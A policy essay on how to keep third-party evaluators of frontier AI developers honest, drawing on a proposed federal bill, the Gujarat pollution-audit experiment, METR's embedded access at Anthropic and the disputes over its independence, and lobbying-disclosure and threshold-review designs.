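Other parts of the bill reduce the pressure on verifiers. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verification organization only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An organization that had followed the department's rules could not be found to have committed such misconduct. This protection might persuade more organizations to apply, but a careless one would have little to lose except its license. The public could not obtain the reports held by the department through freedom-of-information requests,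 and would see only the redacted versions that developers publish.

The duty to hire a verification organization would begin a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client, so it would never take effect if the department licensed none. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and has said that private audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X. Government review would remove the conflict of interest over fees, but a government reviewer could still defer to companies for the other reasons Kwak described.

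### The Gujarat audit experiment

Under both federal texts, and apparently under the Massachusetts proposal, the developer would hire its own evaluators. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

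The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which ran for two years. It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
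2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Engineers revisited a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers also sent independent teams to measure pollution at factories under both systems. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as dust and soot. The independent teams found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

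Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

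The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It also took place where the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report.

### Preventing evaluator shopping

The incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits can be written as an inequality. Suppose a critical report would reduce an evaluator's chance of keeping a client by p, and the client's future business is worth V. If the evaluator hid a problem, the government would discover this with probability q, and the evaluator would then lose L. An evaluator that cared only about money would report honestly if q × L were greater than p × V.

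Suppose a developer's future business is worth $20 million in profit to an evaluator, and a critical report would halve the chance of renewal. Reporting a problem then costs the evaluator $10 million in expected profit. If caught hiding the problem, the evaluator would lose a license worth $60 million. If the government rechecks 10 percent of reports and its rechecks always catch hidden problems, the expected penalty is $6 million, and the evaluator makes more money by hiding the problem. Rechecking 20 percent raises the expected penalty to $12 million, which is enough to make honest reporting more profitable. If a public body assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund, a critical report would lose them almost no business, and a few rechecks would be enough.

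H.R. 9925 includes a version of Gujarat's rechecks but not its random assignment or central payment. Like the bill, Anthropic's draft let the developer choose the evaluator. Both ban fees that depend on the result, but such a ban doesn't reduce p.

Companies might accept a change in who pays for their evaluations. When Anthropic hired Accenture to evaluate it, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A levy on the largest developers could provide the money, and H.R. 9925 would already charge them a fee to cover registration costs.

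Changing who chooses would be harder. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to some securities, because banks had shopped for favorable ratings before the financial crisis. The final law instead required a study and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the board.

Gujarat's solution would also be less effective in AI, for three reasons:

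- **Measurement.** Engineers can repeat a dust reading. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could deceive its developer, both may be honest, so a recheck is weaker evidence of misconduct.
- **Numbers.** Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and very few organizations can do this work today.
- **Continuity.** A new evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, so frequent reassignment would waste much of its time.

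A reasonable compromise would be for the government to assign each developer an evaluator from a licensed pool for a fixed term of perhaps three years. A common fund would pay the evaluators, and a second organization would recheck some of their work. Amuse on X suggests letting evidence from one evaluator carry over to the next, which would make changing evaluators less costly. It also proposes testing evaluators periodically and requiring written reasons when a developer fails an assessment. These measures would matter most to mid-sized challengers, because a slow or unexplained assessment could keep them from competing.

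### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator usually sees what the developer chooses to share. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The idea, which Amodei borrowed from bank supervision, addresses information capture because evaluators can look for problems nobody told them about.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants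 six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Other evaluators get less access. UA.News describes three levels and reports that evaluators at the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. A company with several evaluators could point to how many it has while controlling what most of them publish.

Six people are also too few to audit a frontier developer, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

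The banking precedent is also partly discouraging. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that examiners had become too deferential to banks. One employee told him that examiners were captured within weeks of arriving at a bank. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy, which the Fed denied. Rotating staff would reduce the risk that embedded evaluators come to identify with the company, but some of the knowledge they had acquired would be lost.

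Bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary and the company could end it.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Critics argue that METR does not meet this standard because of its funding, its staff and its need for access.

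The accusation about money spread through a post on X by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer. Protos summarized it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not evaluated whether the accusation was true. Bass claims that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organizations that support METR. Forbes has reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. It later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to his organization. Moskovitz said they were all in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

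METR's own account differs from Bass's. It says it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The donors it names include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. It does not name Coefficient Giving, though it says it has many other supporters.

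The list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR thanks for recommending grants to it. The fund's main source of money has been Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR also receives money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose original donors are harder to identify.

None of this shows that an investor has influenced METR's findings. METR's staff do not get richer when Anthropic's shares rise, and a donor who wanted to protect his investment could find easier ways than funding an organization that criticizes the company. But a donor can affect what evaluators do by deciding which ones survive, without asking for a favorable report. METR could largely resolve this concern by publishing the share of its budget that comes from people or foundations with large holdings in the companies it evaluates, including through pooled funds.

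Critics have a stronger case about staff. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its team includes former Anthropic employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Under Kwak's theory, such ties would make evaluators more trusting of the companies, even with no money involved.

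METR also depends on the companies to some degree, because it could not do much of its work without the access they provide. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* page says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time it still accepted some donations from employees of AI companies, which it has since ruled out.

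METR's published work is some evidence of independence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, criticizing, among other things, how Anthropic had interpreted a staff survey about its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated whether the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to publish the May review. Still, METR's willingness to criticize a report does not show that it would call a profitable model too dangerous to release, which would cost Anthropic far more.

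Accenture has fewer social ties to the AI safety community, but it has a large paid contract with Anthropic. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could afford to lose the contract, but the people doing the evaluations might lose their jobs if it did.

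If H.R. 9925 passed, the Commerce Department would have to decide what "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" means. A strict definition that ruled out former AI company employees, free tokens and donors with AI investments might disqualify METR and most other experienced evaluators, while a loose one might admit firms that earn hundreds of millions from the companies they judge. A better rule would probably ban financial interests, require evaluators to disclose other ties, and have a second evaluator with different ties recheck the most important findings.

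### Government staff

Outside evaluators do not remove the need for public experts, because someone in government has to decide whether an audit is any good. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding for both. Britain has shown that governments can build a team of technical experts, but they have to compete with developers' salaries.

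Funding public experts with industry fees can help but carries some risk. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and these now cover about two-thirds of the cost of reviewing new drugs. The agency used the fees to hire many more reviewers and speed up its decisions. But it negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the agency's review deadlines later had more safety problems, though the agency disputed the analysis. A legislature that funds AI evaluation this way should set the fee itself and not let companies bargain over deadlines in return.

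Experts whom the government hires may also expect to work for a developer later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. A ban on joining a regulated company for a year or two after leaving government would weaken the incentive to favor a future employer, but would discourage some qualified people from applying. Legislators could make the ban shorter for junior staff and longer for those who decide individual cases.

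### Disclosing text that companies supply

American lobbyists must report which bills they worked on and how much they were paid, but not what wording they proposed. Legislators could publish any draft language they receive from an outside group, with the date and the name of the sender. This would apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI, a trade association and Encode. It would provide the documentary evidence of influence that Carpenter and Moss ask for and let critics respond before a vote.

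Members of the European Parliament who lead work on a law must publish their meetings with lobbyists, and since 2023 they have also had to list the outside organizations that gave them input. The list does not show what wording those organizations supplied.

Software can sometimes detect when a bill copies an interest group's draft. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared almost a million state bills with model legislation written by interest groups. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such models over eight years, of which more than 2,100 had become law. But the method worked only because the reporters had the model texts, so it would have missed a private draft like Anthropic's.

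Disclosure would also miss advice that lobbyists give by phone or that a legislator's staff rewrite in their own words. And it could discourage legislators from accepting useful technical corrections if opponents treated every entry as proof of capture. A published record should therefore include a short explanation of why the legislator adopted the language.

### Reviewing the thresholds on a schedule

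Laws written with company help can become outdated in ways that suit companies. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover less of the risk if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. A scheduled review requires someone to check whether the threshold still works, even if the public has lost interest.

H.R. 9925 would require the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years and publish its reasons, but the department could only raise them. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations became as capable of helping to build a weapon as today's largest models, the department would have no power to cover the model's developer, even if it published a finding that the model was dangerous. Allowing changes in both directions, within limits set by Congress, would remove this bias.

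Some scholars would go further and let laws expire unless legislators renew them. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has proposed this for financial regulation, arguing that legislators write laws hurriedly after a crisis and should revisit them when they know more. John Coffee of Columbia replied that an expiry date helps the industry, which will still be paying attention after the public has stopped. His objection seems stronger for frontier AI, where a lapse would leave no rule in force. A safer design would keep existing duties in place during each review and have people other than the developers, such as universities or a public testing body, present evidence first.
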